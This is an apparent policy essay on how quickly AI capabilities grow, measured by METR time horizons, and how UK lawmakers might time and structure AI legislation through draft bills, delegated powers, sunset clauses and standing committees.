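METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The same day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

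If a measure doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2^(t/d). Take the ten months between the draft Online Safety Bill and the introduced one:

- If *d* is 7, there are 10/7 = 1.43 doublings, and 2^1.43 is about 2.7.
- If *d* is 4, there are 10/4 = 2.5 doublings, and 2^2.5 is about 5.7.

If the best model could manage one-hour tasks when ministers published a draft, the best model ten months later could manage tasks of about two hours 40 minutes at the slower rate, or five hours 40 minutes at the faster one. The faster rate describes models released since 2023, so it is the better guide for a bill published now, while the slower rate is more appropriate for 2021.

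| Delay | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 19 months, the Online Safety Bill's time in Parliament after introduction | 6.6 times | 27 times | 81 times |

#### What the multiples leave out

The result depends heavily on *d*, which depends partly on which tasks METR chooses. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate of *d* for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That change alone raises the multiple for a ten-month delay from 3.6 to 5.0. METR also had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that task set.

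Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on this calculation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for them in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the formula uses only the doubling time.

A more basic difficulty is that the same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon may not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

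Test results may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on real tasks inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicted. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic. The METR update found a similar weakness on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

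But progress inside AI companies may be faster than the public trend. According to Newsroom America, an earlier METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

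For legislators, the largest limitation of these figures is that they don't measure whether a legal definition still works. The Online Safety Bill's gap on chatbots became important because of a single company's product release. Models had been improving for years before that without anyone in Parliament worrying about the definition of a search service.

### Why some laws age more slowly

Delay leaves people without the law's protection for longer, and the text may no longer fit the technology when the law takes effect. Faster progress probably makes the wait more harmful for any useful AI law. The risk of a poor fit depends on how legislators write the text.

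Suppose a parliament passed two laws in 2021. One requires safety tests for "programs that answer questions in text". The other requires anyone who runs a computer system to take reasonable care that it does not break into other people's systems. In 2026, the first law would not cover a program that makes videos, but the second would still apply to an AI agent that hacks a company, even if nobody in 2021 had imagined one.

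The real laws differ in the same way. The Automated Vehicles Act and the offence of faking intimate images do not depend on how the software works. The Online Safety Act depends on a fixed list of services, and that list went out of date first.

How long a government can spend on consultation depends partly on what the law contains. Another ten months of discussion will probably not make a law obsolete if it mainly assigns responsibility, though people must still wait for it. If the law depends on a list of current products, a long consultation may improve the list, but products may change in the meantime and leave it out of date.

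But broad responsibilities are harder to follow, as companies complained about Colorado's duty of reasonable care. Someone has to supply the detail eventually.

### Changing the law after it passes

A *delegated power* lets ministers supply that detail in regulations, as the power over chatbots does for services that the Online Safety Act missed. However, MPs and peers cannot amend the regulations.

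Legislators can also write a technical threshold into the law and let another body update it, as the EU did with computing power. This keeps the original rule easy to apply, but the threshold is useful only if officials keep it up to date, and the European Commission has not yet changed it.

Codes of practice, such as the EU's for general-purpose models, are quicker to revise than legislation and can go into more detail. But companies can refuse to sign them, and may receive the details very late.

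A *review clause* requires someone to examine a law, or part of one, by a certain date. The "reasonable excuse" defence for fake intimate images is subject to one. Such a clause sets a deadline for a report but not for a decision, as supporters of copyright reform found.

A *sunset clause* makes a provision expire unless legislators renew it. Colorado has used one for businesses' right to correct violations, which ends in 2030. This gives companies time to learn the rules without making the concession permanent. But if the expiring provision is a duty, companies may delay spending on compliance, and opponents can win by blocking renewal.

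Finally, a committee can carry out *scrutiny after enactment*. The Lords hearing on the Online Safety Act in November 2026 revealed the disagreement with Ofcom over searching for illegal content. No inquiry into a draft could have established how Ofcom would apply the law. But the hearing came three years after Royal Assent, and the committee could not change the text.

### The argument over thin bills

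Ministers can make a law very adaptable by introducing it as a skeleton bill, which contains almost no detail. In November 2021, two House of Lords committees published reports on this practice together, including the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?*. According to UK Parliament, both committees expressed considerable alarm that governments of all parties were using skeleton bills to take sweeping powers, a trend that Brexit and the pandemic had made worse.

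The Hansard Society gives the example of a childcare bill, which the first committee said in 2015 contained "virtually nothing of substance" beyond a vague mission statement. Childcare does not change from month to month as AI does, so fast-changing technology cannot be the only reason ministers leave policy out of bills.

Ministers have a better excuse for delegating powers with AI because, as they argued over chatbots, they may need to act before another suitable bill comes along. The government's general reply to the Lords committees was that Parliament can consider each bill on its merits and decide whether to delegate. It used this argument to reject a special procedure for skeleton bills, according to Parallel Parliament's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023). Parliament does have that choice, but a government with a majority in the Commons rarely loses a vote there.

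The Lords Constitution Committee, quoted by Sargeant and Pannell, objects to ministers seeking powers "simply because substantive policy decisions have not yet been taken". This objection doesn't apply to the EU's computing threshold, because legislators had decided to put heavier duties on the most capable models and left the Commission to adjust the number. It would have applied to AIDA, because the Canadian government had not decided which systems counted as high-impact. The power over chatbots seems closer to AIDA, because ministers had not decided what the duties would be.

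The argument from speed also depends on ministers using their powers quickly. So far they haven't done so for self-driving vehicles or chatbots. A delegated power can spare ministers the wait for another bill, but they still have to make the policy. Parliament could reasonably ask to see draft regulations before it grants such a power, or set a deadline for making them.

Publishing a draft bill does not always solve the problem either. The committee adviser Martin Hoskins told the Lords inquiry that the 33-clause draft Communications Data Bill was "deliberately vague". A committee can ask for more detail, but ministers can only provide it if they have worked it out.

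### Mixed orders

Legislators have several options between preparing a law for years and adding a clause in the last few weeks, and these would let people see a text early without much delay.

#### A 12-week inquiry

People often suggest 12 weeks for an inquiry into a draft bill. The figure matches the old code for government consultations rather than any rule about draft bills. Committees normally need slightly longer to examine a draft, but the inquiry into the Online Safety Bill, a very large bill, took little more than 12 weeks.

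At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would grow about 1.6 times during those 12 weeks. That seems an acceptable delay for finding a definition that does not work. The delay grows if Parliament takes two months to appoint a committee and ministers take three more to respond, as happened with the Online Safety Bill. A deadline for the committee alone would not prevent these extra months.

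#### Only the new clauses

Ministers could publish only the unfamiliar parts of a bill in draft. Sargeant and Pannell suggest two or three months for an inquiry into such a draft and cite a precedent from 2012, when the justice committee examined the more technical clauses of the Children and Families Bill. The Treasury also routinely publishes technical tax clauses in draft before the annual Finance Bill.

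This would have suited the AI clause in the cyber bill, because witnesses could have commented on a draft while the rest of the bill continued through Parliament. It would have suited the self-driving vehicle scheme much less well, because its parts depend on one another. Ministers would also decide which clauses counted as new, and might leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble.

#### A standing committee on AI law

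With a permanent committee on AI law, Parliament would not have to appoint one for each draft. The committee's members could build expertise and examine regulations as well as bills. AI provisions have recently appeared in British bills on data, policing and cyber security, so a committee that followed the subject across departments might notice gaps that others miss.

Sargeant and Pannell warn that select committees have limited time. They reject giving these committees full responsibility for bills, partly because it could crowd out inquiries into government policy, and prefer to put two or three members of the relevant select committee on each public bill committee. The same approach could work for AI bills, and those members would bring knowledge from the draft stage into the formal debates.

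A standing committee would still need a draft bill to scrutinise. In June 2025 Lucy Powell, then leader of the Commons, said that ministers decide case by case whether to publish a bill in draft, according to Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2025). Unless that changed, ministers could delay giving the committee a text, as they have delayed the AI bill. In 2017 the Lords Constitution Committee suggested a small incentive to publish drafts. It said that those who arrange parliamentary business should take scrutiny in draft into account when they decide how much time a bill gets.

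#### Powers that expire

In an emergency, Parliament could give ministers a power at once but make it expire unless both Houses renewed it after a consultation. It did something close to this with surveillance in July 2014, when it passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act within a week and set it to expire at the end of 2016. The draft Investigatory Powers Bill followed in 2015, and Parliament passed the permanent law about a month before the deadline.

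For AI, the consultation would need its own date, well before the power expired. Otherwise ministers could wait until the power had nearly expired and ask Parliament to renew it in a hurry because companies and regulators had come to depend on it. Parliament would also have to decide what happened to tests already under way if the power lapsed. A two-year limit would leave time for a 12-week consultation, a short inquiry into a permanent clause and a bill to enact it, provided ministers started in the first few months.
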